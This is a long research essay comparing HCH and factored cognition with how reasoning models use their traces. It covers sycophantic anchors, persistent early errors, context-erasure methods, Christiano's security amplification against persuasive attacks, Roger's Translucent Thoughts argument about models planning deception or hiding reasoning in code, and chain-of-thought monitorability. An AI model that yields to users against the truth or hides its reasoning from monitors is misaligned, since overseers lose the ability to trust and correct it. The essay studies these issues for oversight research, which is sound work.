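The 2023 cue may no longer work. In *Sycophantic Anchors*, Duszenko (2026) studied four small reasoning models and reports that a bare "I think it's X" does not reliably mislead them. Duszenko therefore had a language model generate five-turn conversations in which the user describes a personal stake or uncertainty and then suggests a wrong answer. In one, the user asks what happens at the boundaries of tectonic plates. The right answer is earthquakes and volcanoes, but the user, whose grandmother's village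 was destroyed by a tsunami, suggests tidal waves and sedimentation. The model starts well, but in its fifth sentence it mentions the village and leans towards the user's answer, and it becomes more likely to answer wrongly than correctly.

To find such turning points, Duszenko had the model continue the trace 20 times from just before each sentence and 20 times from just after it. A sentence counted as an anchor if it changed the share of correct answers by at least 50 percentage points. In one 8-billion-parameter model, 87% of the traces that ended in agreement with the user contained an anchor, compared with 13% of those that reached the right answer. In the first group, anchors were most common between 5% and 15% of the way through the trace. In all four models, agreement with the user built up during the reasoning, and the prompt alone did not determine it.

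If an HCH tree handled the tsunami conversation, the person at the top would still read about the village, but a copy given only the question "What happens at the boundaries of tectonic plates?" would have no reason to mention tidal waves.

When a hint sways a model, it usually affects both its reasoning and its answer. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested models that read both images and text. The rate at which the models gave in to the user in their reasoning differed from the rate in their answers by only 1.39 percentage points on average, and by 0.77 when the user kept pressing. Isolating only the final step from the hint would therefore not be enough, because the reasoning passed to that step would already be biased.

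*From Inertia to Objectivity* (2026) reports the nearest recent parallel to the 2023 result, in software agents that search the web. According to the paper, an agent that judges search results in its own working context tends to rationalise what it has already done. Even when explicitly told to filter aggressively, the agent filtered out irrelevant pages less well than a separate judge with a clean context. The test used only 50 queries and GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model.

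### Sentences that steer the rest

A trace can depend on its own earlier sentences as well as on the prompt. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues measured this in *Thought Anchors* (2025), using a method Duszenko later adapted. They tested a 14-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output, using ten hard mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They chose one correct and one incorrect trace for each problem, and the traces averaged 144 sentences. For each sentence, the model continued the trace 100 times with the sentence in place and 100 times from just before it, writing a replacement each time. They then compared the final answers, leaving out continuations whose replacement meant the same as the original sentence.

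Sentences that set out a plan or abandoned an earlier idea had the most influence. Calculations had much less, although they made up about a third of all sentences. An older method, which interrupts the model and forces an immediate answer, makes calculations look most important. The two results are compatible because a calculation can produce the answer even if an earlier plan made that calculation nearly certain.

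One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasons that each of the five digits takes four binary digits, which gives 20. From sentence 6 to sentence 12, its chance of reaching the right answer falls. In sentence 13 it decides to convert the number to decimal first, and the chance rises sharply. It gets 419,430, which needs 19 binary digits, and then notices the conflict with 20. After checking its arithmetic, it explains in sentence 66 that the first 6 is 0110 in binary and that the leading zero doesn't count.

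Bogdan and colleagues also blocked the model's attention to individual sentences and recorded which later sentences changed. Blocking sentence 12, where the model decides to recheck the 20, directly affected sentence 66. The lack of isolation helped in this case. In a tree, one copy could have returned 19 and another 20, but somebody would then have needed to see both numbers and the working behind them to find out why they differed.

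The evidence comes mainly from 20 traces by one small model, and the team calls the work preliminary. The measures of influence also correlate only weakly with one another, at about 0.2.

### When the beginning is wrong

If early plans shape the rest of a trace, early mistakes should be hard to undo. *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* (2025) tested this on problems from the 2024 AIME. Each model received the first 15% of ten wrong traces and continued each one 16 times. Accuracy was nearly 20 points lower than when the model started afresh. In a similar test in *Well Begun, Half Done* (2025), a wrong beginning lowered accuracy by up to 27.5 points and a right one raised it by up to 20.2. Adding "wait" or "however" after the wrong beginning did not help the models recover.

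*Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examines 484 failed traces from four models. The researchers had a language model look for the earliest wrong commitment in each trace, meaning a bad assumption or an unjustified leap rather than an arithmetic slip. In 89% of the failures, the reasoning model made such a commitment and never revised it, even if it later checked its work. For a 20-billion-parameter model, restarting just before the commitment led to a correct answer 17.5% of the time, compared with 6.7% when restarting from a later self-check with the commitment still in the context.

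The 89% figure covers only traces that failed, so it doesn't measure how often a model recovers from an early error. Most restarts failed too, which suggests that many of these problems were too hard for the model. The largest model's failures fit the pattern less often, at 80%, and a restart method based on these findings did not improve that model's results.

*How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested separately whether models notice a bad line of thought and whether they escape it. Models were shown a problem together with someone else's reasoning about an unrelated one, such as a polynomial problem with reasoning about photosynthesis. When asked whether the reasoning addressed the problem, most of the models usually answered correctly. But when the same text appeared in their own unfinished trace, they tended to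 continue the unrelated reasoning. Larger models were more easily distracted than smaller ones when the inserted text was short. A model can thus fail to judge a passage in its own trace that it would judge well outside it, much as the case for isolation predicts.

Even a rejected idea may influence later steps. *Contextual Drag* (2026) compares this possibility to anchoring in people, where a number continues to influence their estimates after they learn that it is worthless. R1's repeated returns to 240 would be consistent with this influence, though one trace is weak evidence.

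Help from other traces reduces the damage from a wrong beginning. In *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models*, several traces worked on the same problem in parallel and occasionally exchanged summaries of at most 256 tokens. For a 14-billion-parameter model, this reduced the points lost after a wrong beginning from 19.88 to 7.81. The setup partly resembles HCH, since the traces worked separately and exchanged only short messages.

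*Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) also made models better at recovering from early mistakes, by having them continue from the openings of failed attempts during training. All these experiments used open models well behind the leading ones of late 2026, so the size of the effect today is uncertain. Each step can still depend on all earlier ones, because the models are designed that way.

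### Reading a trace in the wrong order

One result seems to suggest otherwise. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) let three models finish their reasoning, shuffled the lines of each trace, and asked the same model to answer without further reasoning. On 2025 AIME problems, gpt-oss-120b scored 91.3% with the original traces and 90.9% with the shuffled ones. With all the letters masked, leaving only numbers and symbols, it scored 96.0%.

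The shuffling experiment doesn't show that the lines are independent, because it tests only how a model reads an answer off a finished trace. The model wrote each line with the earlier lines in view, before any shuffling. A model may be able to read the answer off shuffled lines even if they couldn't have been written in that order.

Finished traces are also repetitive. One trace printed in the paper contains its answer, 70, seven times, so a line with the answer is easy to find wherever it ends up. The score fell to 73.3% when the team masked the correct answer throughout the traces, and to zero when they masked every digit. Inserting a false answer three times as often as the true one left the score unchanged, so the model wasn't just picking the most frequent candidate.

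The result is weaker for programming. The abstract gives a loss of less than half a point from shuffling lines, but the paper's figures for programming problems show losses of 9.6, 6.9 and 2.5 points for the three models. This isn't surprising, because the order of lines is part of a program's meaning.

Models may also process the order of the steps in a trace even when the answer doesn't depend on it. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) compared models' attention to real traces with their attention to the same sentences in shuffled order. The differences were near zero for a very small model and largest for R1, at 7 to 19 points.

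The shuffling result is therefore compatible with *Thought Anchors*. Sentence 13 in the binary-digit problem matters because it starts the calculation that the model writes next. Once that calculation is on the page, the model can read off "19" without sentence 13. Similarly, the person at the top of an HCH tree can add three products in any order. The difference is that the copies who worked out those products did not see each other's work.

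### Mistakes in earlier turns

Reasoning models do seem to avoid one kind of dependence. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses a task designed to need no planning. The model gets a dictionary that assigns whole numbers to five-letter words. At every turn the user names one or more words, and the model adds their numbers to a running total. The researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with invented ones, a chosen share of them wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100.

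Models that answered without thinking first did worse the more mistakes there were in their own past replies. This effect is called self-conditioning. Larger models did better with a long but correct history, but mistakes in the history still made them less accurate. Language models learn to produce likely continuations of text, and after a run of wrong totals, another wrong total is likely.

With thinking switched on, Qwen3 models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier reply was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have taught the models to aim for success instead of continuing the pattern of earlier replies, or that the models may approach each turn afresh because the software removes the thinking from earlier turns. In the traces the team read, the models did not refer back to their earlier answers.

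The second explanation describes a partial form of isolation. In support of it, the team found that ordinary models also did better when they could see only the most recent turns, whereas telling models to check their earlier totals didn't reliably help. This explanation would reconcile the result with the experiments on wrong beginnings, where the error is in the trace the model is still writing. Here the error is in an old reply that the model can disregard, so the experiment doesn't show that thinking models can recover from a mistake in their current reasoning.

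### What a copy misses

Hiding old turns works in the running-total task because the model needs only the last total and the new words, but in few tasks can one number replace the earlier steps. In the 2023 comparison, separate contexts lowered accuracy by 4.2 points relative to chain of thought. Accuracy fell in all four collections, most in elementary science.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues found that the model sometimes wrote subquestions that nobody could answer without seeing the original question. For example, if the original question is whether the bands LostAlone and Guster had the same number of members, a subquestion might be "How many members did the other band have?" This is clear within a single context, but an isolated copy of the model can only guess or reply that the question is unclear. The model did not reliably fix such subquestions, and sometimes repeated them and still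 got no answer.

A copy can also misread a question without anyone noticing. If Hugh asks how strong the bridge's cables are, the copy might give their strength when new, because it doesn't know that the bridge is 80 years old. Hugh would get a plausible number that answers a different question. In strong HCH he could follow up, but he would have to suspect a mistake first.

One remedy is to put more background into each question, but this gives up some of the protection. If Hugh forwards the whole conversation so that his copy will understand him, he forwards the mayor's opinion too. He has to know which parts are relevant and which are misleading, and often he can't tell until he has the answer.

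Designers of AI systems face the same choice. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) describes an agent that decides what context each language model call receives. The call that works out what the user wants must not receive the earlier failed attempts, while the call that evaluates the current approach needs the full history. HCH has one rule for every subquestion, and the person asking is responsible for including everything the copy needs in the question.

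## Does a reasoning model have the memory that HCH denies its members?

Each copy of Hugh has answered no earlier questions, so if Hugh leaves something out of a question, the copy can't remember it from a previous one. A reasoning model can keep information in the trace it is writing, in records that software saves between traces, and in its weights, which are numbers set during training that stay fixed while the model answers. Of these, the 2016 definition of HCH rules out only the saved records.

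### In the trace, between traces and in the weights

The weights are the simplest case. They correspond to the schooling and childhood memories that every copy of Hugh shares and may use. A copy can't add what it learns to the memories the next copy starts with, just as a model can't store what it learns during a run in fixed weights. In iterated amplification the weights do change, but only in the distillation step of each round.

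The definition of HCH rules out memory between traces, since the machine's reply depends only on the question. A standalone request to a language model meets this condition because its context contains nothing from earlier requests. Most products relax this condition. A chat program includes the earlier conversation in the context with each new message, sometimes without the reasoning behind the earlier replies, and an agent can save notes to a file and open them a week later.

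HCH allows the kind of memory a model has within a trace, because Hugh remembers what he has thought and asked since his hour began. The difference is length. R1-Zero could write 32,768 tokens on one problem, very roughly 25,000 words, and still look back at any of them at the end. A worker with 15 minutes couldn't read that much. If the whole trace counts as one member's working time, the memory is allowed under HCH, but that member works far longer than anyone in Ought's trees. If each stretch of the trace counts as a separate member, every member sees everything its predecessors wrote.

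| Kind of memory | In a reasoning model | Weak HCH | Strong HCH and Ought's designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within one piece of work | The question and the trace so far | Allowed while the member's time lasts | Allowed |
| Between pieces of work | Chat history, saved notes | Forbidden | Allowed, through pointers, follow-up questions and saved workspaces |
| Fixed in advance | The weights | Allowed, and the same for every copy | Allowed, and the same for every copy |

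Strong HCH mostly lifts the ban on memory, since Hugh can return to a copy that remembers their last exchange. If he took all his questions to a single copy in one long conversation, the tree would be reduced to one long-lived thinker and would no longer involve factored cognition.

With real workers, the memory has to be stored outside their heads. Ought, which prefers to replace the worker at every subcall, would also give each follow-up question to someone new, who reads the record of the conversation so far. In another design, the workspaces persist after somebody has answered. Each begins with an empty answer, and workers take turns making a small improvement or passing. When a worker changes an answer, the software marks the workspace where the question was asked as stale, so that somebody will look at it again. Without this, an answer becomes final as soon as a worker submits it. The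 workers still remember nothing from one turn to the next, so all the memory is in the documents, and Ought wants each worker to see only a fixed amount of text at a time.

### High and low bandwidth

Denying HCH's members memory does little to limit them if a single message can contain a whole book. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (William Saunders, 2018) distinguishes two versions of the overseer, the person in the amplification loop. A high-bandwidth overseer has between 15 minutes and a day, reads as much of the input as the time allows, and accepts any request in ordinary language. A low-bandwidth overseer may see only questions and helpers' answers that belong to a finite set of inputs, but can pass anything larger to other copies without looking at it.

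The limit is this severe for security reasons. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano defines an attack as a sequence of messages that makes an agent stop behaving cooperatively, such as a clever argument for sabotaging the group. If a copy misbehaves by chance, on one day in a million, the other copies can outvote it. Outvoting doesn't work against an attack, because an argument that corrupts one copy will also corrupt the others that read it. The first corrupted copy can also spread the argument in its own messages. The more copies a tree uses, the more likely one of them is to come across an attack.

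Christiano's proposed defence relies on questions getting simpler further down the tree. Suppose that every attack has at least a certain complexity. If members split every question until the pieces are simpler than that, no member ever reads an attack.

For this to work, a subquestion has to reveal less than the question it came from. For example, a copy asked "When did it happen?" about some event can't tell whether the original question was about the event helping to cause the Great Depression or about it being a consequence of the Spanish flu. Christiano estimates that if each question produces 16 subquestions, each subquestion must leave out about five bits of information about the original.

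He then asked how many simple questions a team could check for attacks. Someone who writes a question every 30 seconds, full-time, produces about 200,000 a year, so ten people produce two million. A deliberate search should find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling does. On this basis he felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ questions would contain no attack, felt unsafe assuming this for numbers like 10³⁰, and wasn't sure where in between attacks would begin.

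Saunders uses 10⁸ and 10³⁰ as sizes for the set of inputs that the overseer may see. An input chosen from the smaller set carries about 27 bits, and one from the larger set about 100. Saunders calculates that this range corresponds to 10 to 38 words of typical English, or 6 to 24 pixels of a greyscale image.

Christiano himself measured a question's complexity by probability rather than message length. He imagined picking questions at random by any sensible strategy, and defined a question's complexity as −log µ, where µ is the probability of picking it. On this measure, a long but familiar text can be less complex than a short, strange one. He expected somebody to find a better definition.

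If the human overseer can only ever see 100 million different inputs, somebody could record the overseer's reply to each one and replace the overseer with a lookup table. Saunders concludes that anyone who doubts that a lookup table could do a task, however many times the system consults it, should also doubt that a low-bandwidth overseer could.

Some abilities would suffer. Someone translating French reads the whole sentence and can't explain every choice, but in this scheme no member is allowed to see the whole sentence. Christiano accepted that translations would get worse and that, after enough rounds, the system might know no French and could only suggest consulting a dictionary. He thought this might be tolerable if the system could learn to use outside help safely, including human translators. Recognising a cat in a photograph would also require a long chain of reasoning about ears,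 then the angles between lines, and finally single pixels.

The choice therefore affects what the AI learns from people. The AI can pick up human common sense from a high-bandwidth overseer, and people could try a version of that scheme soon. If the overseer is low-bandwidth, people first have to work out explicit rules of reasoning for the AI to learn. Saunders became more nervous about iterated amplification after concluding that Christiano's main proposal was the low-bandwidth version.

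### What a trace carries forward

A reasoning model has much more bandwidth than either overseer. Each forward pass can use all the text so far and stored numbers from earlier passes.

In every layer, a forward pass computes two lists of numbers for the current token, a key and a value. When a later pass reaches the same layer, it computes a third kind of list, a query, and compares it with the keys of all earlier tokens. The better a key matches, the more of that token's value goes into the calculation. Keys and values don't change once computed, so the software stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them.

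HCH has no equivalent of a model's key-value cache. If a copy of Hugh writes "19" in a note, the next copy gets only those two digits. When a model writes "19" in a trace, later passes can also use the keys and values for those digits, which depend on everything that came before, including the calculation that led to 19 and whether 19 agreed with an earlier result.

The cache is much larger than the text. Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues estimate that a small model's cache for a million-token trace fills an H100, an AI chip with tens of gigabytes of memory. The text would fit in a few megabytes. Anyone with the model and the full text can recompute the cache, so it contains no more information than the text. But it stores results that the model has already worked out, including some that aren't written in the text.

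This changes once the software deletes part of the text. If it deletes the calculation but keeps "19", the model has to compute new keys and values for "19" from the text that now comes before it. Any information about the calculation in the old keys and values is lost unless the remaining text also contains it. Ought describes a similar problem with people who edit a shared workspace. One person who made all the edits would remember every version, but if a series of workers made them, each would know only the current version.

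Deleting text therefore tests how much a model needs, because it removes both the words and whatever the cache held about them.

### Thinking in chunks

In *The Markovian Thinker*, Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025) made models reason with a short memory. "Markovian" describes a process whose next step depends only on its present state. Every reasoning trace is trivially Markovian if the state includes all the text so far. They aimed to keep the state at a constant size however long the model thinks.

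Their procedure is called Delethink, and its main version works as follows:

1. The model gets the problem and writes up to 8,192 tokens. If it finishes within that limit, the procedure ends.
2. Otherwise, the software clears the context and the key-value cache. It builds a new prompt from the problem, the first 100 tokens of the trace (which may contain a plan) and the last 4,096 tokens.
3. The model processes this prompt from scratch and writes up to 4,096 more tokens.
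4. The software repeats steps 2 and 3 until the model finishes or has used five chunks.

This gives the model 8K + 4 × 4K, or about 24,000 tokens of thinking, though it never has more than about 8,000 in context at once. It works like Ought's chain of workers with notes, except that the next worker gets the last few pages of the previous worker's draft instead of a note.

The team took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate the larger R1, and trained it further on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. The reward was 1 for a correct answer within a budget of 24,000 tokens and 0 otherwise. If the model wrote an important result too early in a chunk, it could no longer see that result in the next one and was less likely to earn the reward, so training favoured writing important results near the end of each chunk. For comparison, the team also trained the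 same model with the same budget in one ordinary context.

The model with the short memory did slightly better on three sets of competition problems and at least as well on graduate-level science questions and programming. A model trained with a single context of 8,000 tokens scored 5.5% lower, which shows that the short-memory model did use the additional chunks.

When the team let both models think for longer than in training, the ordinary model stopped improving at about its training limit, while the short-memory model kept improving up to 128,000 tokens. It needed up to 140,000 tokens to solve some 2025 AIME problems. After 150 more training steps with a 96,000-token budget, it scored 49% on the 2024 AIME, with traces that averaged 36,000 tokens.

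The team mainly wanted to reduce compute. In an ordinary trace, each new token attends to all the earlier ones, so attention compute grows with the square of the trace's length. With fixed-size chunks, it grows in proportion to the length. For traces averaging about 95,000 tokens, they estimated that training would take 27 H100-months the ordinary way and 7 with chunks. Below roughly 30,000 tokens, chunks save no compute because the model must process all the carried text twice.

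More surprisingly, models often worked well in chunks without being trained to. Without this training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model did about as well with 8K chunks as with a full context. Aghajohari and colleagues also tried Alibaba's Qwen3 30B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which were too large for them to train. With 16K chunks, both came close to their usual scores or matched them. Scored by majority answer over several attempts, gpt-oss-120b got 161 of the science questions right with chunks and 159 without, and Qwen3 got 138 either way.

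The team suggests that human reasoning may also be roughly Markovian, since people write down the results they will need later, and that models learn this habit from human text. Repetition probably helps too, because a model that states its answer seven times in one trace is likely to have stated it somewhere in the last 4,000 tokens.

It is less clear why a shorter memory sometimes gave better results than a full one. Models struggle to recover from a wrong start, so forgetting it could help, but the experiments don't test this, and the first 100 tokens stay in the prompt even if they contain a bad plan. Part of the benefit may instead come from thinking for longer. The ordinary model, trained without chunks, gained nearly 4% when the team ran it in 8K chunks, but the gain disappeared with 16K chunks. The team suspects that a model that never sees more than 8,000 tokens behaves as if it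 had plenty of its budget left, and so keeps working.

### Where the short memory fails

The results get worse as chunks shrink. With 2K chunks, the untrained R1 imitations almost never finished within their budget and rarely came close to their usual scores. A model trained with 2K chunks improved on its starting point but stayed behind those trained with 4K and 8K. The larger models, Qwen3 and gpt-oss-120b, already did worse with 8K chunks than with 16K.

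The team also varied the amount of text carried over while keeping the chunk at 8K tokens. The R1 imitations, which had up to 14 billion parameters, did about equally well with 1,000 tokens carried over as with 7,000. Qwen3 did better with more carried-over text on the mathematics and programming problems, but not on the science questions, where its traces were shorter. Qwen3 probably benefited from the extra text because its developers had trained it with much longer contexts, so it had less need to repeat itself. If so, the models that wrote the longest traces also relied most on text further back.

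Aghajohari and colleagues then looked for a task that would make the method fail, and chose crosswords. A solver needs the current grid and all the words found so far, and it loses any word that isn't in the carried text. On 7 × 7 puzzles, both large models did about as well as with a full context. On 14 × 14 puzzles they did worse, though they still solved some. Neither model had been trained with chunks, so doing that might narrow the gap.

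The crosswords suggest that the amount a solver must keep in mind at once is what matters, and this can be small even when the solution is long. Competition problems are written for people to solve with a few sheets of paper. A large computer program or a legal case with thousands of documents is more like the big crossword, and developers now build agents for those kinds of work.

### Six tokens or four thousand

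The carried text can hold far more information than Christiano's limits allow. The small model's vocabulary has about 150,000 tokens, so each token can carry at most about 17 bits, and the 4,096 carried tokens can hold up to about 70,000 bits. Christiano's range ended at 100 bits, or about six freely chosen tokens.

Real text is far more predictable than a random string of tokens, so it contains fewer bits. Saunders's conversion implies about 2.7 bits per English word, so 4,096 tokens, or about 3,000 words, contain about 8,000 bits. That is still 80 times the number that Christiano considered unsafe. Even the 1,000 carried tokens that were enough for the R1 imitations contain about 2,000 bits.

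These comparisons are rough because Christiano measured how unlikely a question is, not how long it is, but the gap is too wide for that difference to close. Delethink removes most of a trace's memory and still leaves the messages far too large for low-bandwidth oversight. The experiment included no messages near 100 bits, and the results with 2K chunks, which carry 1,000 tokens, give little reason to think that a single chain could work with so few. A tree might, because its members can use pointers to pass material along without reading it, whereas the model has to read everything carried into each chunk.

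The high-bandwidth overseer is a closer match. Three thousand words is about as much as a person can read in 15 minutes, and more than enough for a persuasive argument. If a misleading passage appears in one chunk, the model can repeat it near the end and so pass it to the next chunk, which the same model writes. Aghajohari and colleagues designed their method to save computation, and it offers no particular protection against this.

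### Erasing the working

Delethink deletes text by age. The alternative is to delete the working on a subproblem as soon as the model has solved it. Yang, Srebro and colleagues (2025), in *PENCIL*, trained small models to do this with three special markers: one opens a subproblem, one separates the working from the answer, and one closes the subproblem. When the closing marker appears, the software deletes the markers and the working and keeps the answer:

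context + working + answer → context + answer

To multiply 351 by 5019, such a model would open a subproblem for 300 × 5019, work it out, write 1,505,700 and close it. After three subproblems, the context would hold the question and three products, the same information that the top member of Ought's tree has. Subproblems can contain further subproblems, as in the tree.

PENCIL resembles HCH in that the model no longer sees the working behind an answer once it has solved the subproblem. But while it works on a subproblem, the original question and the earlier answers are still in its context, whereas an HCH member sees only what it is passed.

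Erasing can greatly reduce the context a model needs. One test problem asks whether a logical formula can be made true by choosing values for some of its variables, whatever values the others take. With ten variables, solving it took up to 151,661 tokens of context when nothing was erased, and 649 with erasing. On a simpler problem, which asks whether any assignment of values to ten variables makes a formula true, ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning was right 50% of the time, the rate expected from guessing, and PENCIL was right 100% of the time. Using PENCIL, a model with 25 million parameters solved 97% of full-sized versions of Einstein's puzzle, in which clues determine who lives in which of five houses.

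Yang and colleagues also proved that a transformer with this rule can carry out a computation that takes T steps and S cells of memory by writing a number of tokens proportional to T, while keeping its context length at most proportional to S. An ordinary trace needs a context length proportional to T because it can't erase anything. With a context of polynomial length and no limit on time, an erasing model could therefore solve any problem in PSPACE, the same class of problems that debate can solve with perfect play.

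The experiments show that a transformer can work well after some of its text is erased. But the models learned from traces written by a program that was built to solve each problem and place the markers correctly. A general reasoning model would also have to determine for itself what counts as a subproblem and what it will need again.

### Compaction, and what forgetting costs

Agents that work for hours run into this difficulty in practice, because they fill even a very long context. *Reasoning with Context Management and External Memory* (Sung, Hartmann and Zhou, 2026) describes how the oldest text drops out first if nobody plans for this. That text may include the user's instructions, so the work can fail completely. The usual remedy is compaction, in which the model summarizes the earlier text before the context is full and then continues from the summary.

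Models can learn to write these summaries in different ways. InftyThink trains a model on worked examples that already include summaries. SUPO needs no example summaries because it trains summarising through reinforcement learning. Either kind of summary can preserve an early clue that Delethink would lose unless the clue was in the first 100 tokens or the model had repeated it. A summary is also closer to a message in HCH than the tail of a draft is, because it is meant to give a successor the information it needs.

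Sung and colleagues point out two drawbacks of any such forgetting. If the model reached a wrong conclusion, it can't search the deleted reasoning for the mistake. It may also have to solve the same subproblem repeatedly, as an HCH tree does.

To address the second drawback, they added a store outside the context to PENCIL. The model can write the answer to a subproblem there and read it back when the same subproblem comes up again. One test was the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items whose total weight stays under a limit. A step-by-step solution needs the best value obtainable from the first few items with a certain capacity left, and the same combinations of items and capacity recur. In the training traces, the version with the store used slightly more tokens than plain PENCIL for the smallest problems and fewer from about seven items on, with the gap growing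 quickly after that. The store cut the number of tokens at least tenfold for finding the longest sequence of letters that two strings share in the same order, but doubled it for a shortest-path problem with no repeated work to avoid.

These models were tiny, with at most 25 million parameters, except in one test with GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. The store also doesn't address the first drawback, because it keeps answers without the reasoning behind them, so a wrong answer stays wrong every time the model reads it. Ought's persistent workspaces would handle this better, because a worker can reopen the workspace where the error began.

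## Can an overseer read the reasoning?

Reopening a workspace to look for a mistake helps only if the overseer can follow what is there. HCH seems to guarantee this only for the questions and answers, which Hugh writes in ordinary language for other copies of himself. An overseer still has to find time to read them.

### Readable messages, private thoughts

If Hugh decides the bridge is safe because he likes the engineer, he may still write about the cables and sincerely believe they persuaded him.

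An overseer can read any message in the tree, but reading all of them can take too long. At one minute per answer, reading Ought's tree of 10,101 people would take about a month of full-time work, and the ten-level tree of 1,111,111,111 people would take more than 9,000 years. An overseer who already suspects an answer can read the ten subanswers behind it, pick out the wrong one, read the ten behind that, and so on. In the ten-level tree, this finds the source of the error after at most 90 answers. But the overseer has to recognise the wrong answer at each level, and members delegate questions because they don't know the answers.

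A single trace is short by comparison. One at R1-Zero's limit of 32,768 tokens takes about two hours to read. The model also adds a token to the trace after every forward pass, while Hugh can think for most of his hour before he writes a word. But readers know roughly what a person means by "the cables are strong enough". Researchers have to test whether a model's words have the same connection to what it computes.

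### Roger's three hypotheses

In 2023 Fabien Roger, an alignment researcher, described a future in which AI systems do their most important thinking in text. It rests on three hypotheses:

1. The first systems able to automate all cognitive tasks will have large language models at their core.
2. A language model can't find an effective plan to defeat humanity in a single forward pass.
3. Language models will solve complex tasks by writing English text that contains the results of intermediate steps.

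Roger called these the Translucent Thoughts hypotheses and gave them a probability of about 20% if such systems arrived before 2030.

The second hypothesis depends on a forward pass being limited to about one serial step per layer. Roger expected models before 2030 to have fewer than 2,000 layers. A typical large model of the time had about 80, and depth has grown slowly with size, roughly as the number of weights to the power of 0.3. By this rule, a 2,000-layer model would need around 3,000 trillion weights, which Roger thought nobody could afford to train by 2030.

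Roger also thought 2,000 steps were too few for a plan of this kind, partly by analogy with people. A neuron takes about a millisecond to fire, so someone who works out a complex deceptive plan in a few minutes uses more than 100,000 serial steps. The analogy is loose, since a layer can do far more at once than a neuron.

A model can take many more serial steps by writing out its reasoning than it can in one forward pass. If it writes 4,000 tokens and only one in ten carries useful information forward, it still gets 400 times as many steps, or 32,000 for an 80-layer model. A plan that needs many serial steps therefore has to go through the text, where someone can read it.

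A model could in principle write in a private code. Roger thought English more likely, because a model learns most of what it knows about reasoning from human text and would have to rebuild much of that knowledge to think in another language. Reinforcement learning would help little, since the new language would be useful only once much of it was in place.

The safe system that Roger sketched on this basis looks much like HCH. A language model reads the user's task and delegates parts of it to other language models, which delegate further. The models can use tools such as file readers and search programs, and they communicate only in English that carries no meaning beyond what a person would understand from it. Oversight software selects passages for people to check. On critical tasks, several independent teams inspect each message before it reaches the next model, and if the system comes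 up with a new concept, people pause it until they understand it. No single part is capable enough to plan a deception within one forward pass, and any longer planning would appear in the messages.

Such oversight would need a very low error rate. In Roger's example, the system produces one deceptive plan an hour and the overseers miss one in a million. If that rate held for ten years, the system would produce 87,600 plans, with about an 8% chance that at least one gets through. If people instead retrain the system after each plan they catch, so that the next one takes 1% longer to appear, it produces only about 680 plans in ten years and the chance falls below 0.1%.

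Roger claimed only that the thoughts are translucent, which is weaker than transparent. The model can do small amounts of work inside each pass without writing it down, and after further training its English might contain information that people can't read. Roger would stop calling the thoughts translucent if a reader could make out only small parts of the text. He also warned that systems of this kind would not be safe by default.

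### A stricter demand

In 2022, Tamera Lanham proposed externalized reasoning oversight, which means making a language model think out loud and checking the thinking as well as the answer. For this to work, the reasoning has to be authentic, meaning that it includes the important steps, states them straightforwardly, and actually causes the answer. Lanham wanted researchers first to develop tests of authenticity, then to build models that pass them, and only then to screen the reasoning for things like deception or power-seeking. One suggestion for building such models was to use fewer layers, so that a model would depend more on what it writes.

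A model that answers "A" at once and then writes four paragraphs of invented reasons fails Lanham's test. Roger considered this harmless as long as the model can't do anything catastrophic without writing down at least some of the relevant steps. Roger's version therefore needs no general test of authenticity, but it depends heavily on the second hypothesis, because an overseer would have no written plan to read if the model could do its dangerous planning in a single forward pass.

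Ought also wanted written reasoning that reflects how the answer was reached, and tried to get it through factored cognition. If each subquestion is answered in a fresh context, the final step can use only the written answers. In the 2023 comparison, using separate contexts made the final answer depend more on the written reasoning.

All of these schemes, including HCH, face the objection that an overseer who reads the reasoning behind a plan can spot bad intentions more easily than omissions. An AI system might cause great harm as a side effect it never considered. For example, its plan for a new kind of power station could be honest and complete and contain no thought of hurting anyone, and the overseer would have to work out the consequences alone.

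### Legible, faithful and needed

Three properties of a trace are worth distinguishing. Suppose a model calculates 351 × 5019 by writing three products and adding them. The trace is legible if a reader can follow it. It is faithful if the model actually got its answer by adding those products. It is needed if the model could not have reached the answer without writing.

A model that has memorised the answer 1,761,669 can still write out a calculation that is legible but neither faithful nor needed. Another model might depend completely on a shorthand that no one else understands, so its text is needed but not legible to others. Roger's argument requires the text to be needed for hard tasks and partly legible, and Lanham's also requires it to be faithful.

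Legibility is the easiest to measure. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to grade traces for legibility and for coverage, which is whether a trace contains all the reasoning a person would need to produce the same answer. The team, from Google DeepMind, first damaged traces deliberately to check that the grader detected it. Several leading models of the time scored high on difficult problems. The team presents this as a measure of how models write by default, not as a replacement for tests against a model that is trying to be evasive.

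A grader may approve text that a reader can't use. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) tests whether readers can use a stronger model's trace by giving weaker models longer and longer openings of it and measuring how often they then answer correctly. On 84,396 traces from 12 models, covering mathematics, science and law-school admission questions, the best open models did relatively poorly on this measure. The test is closer than a grader's approval to what HCH requires, since a message in the tree helps only to the extent that the next member can use it. It also fits the position of an overseer, who is often less capable than the model.

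Training for correct answers may make traces harder to read. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) reports that training on correctness alone gave the least legible traces, although they scored only 2.1 points below those of the original model. OpenAI has published samples of GPT-5.5's reasoning written in clipped phrases such as "Need follow weird instruction," which a person can follow with some effort.

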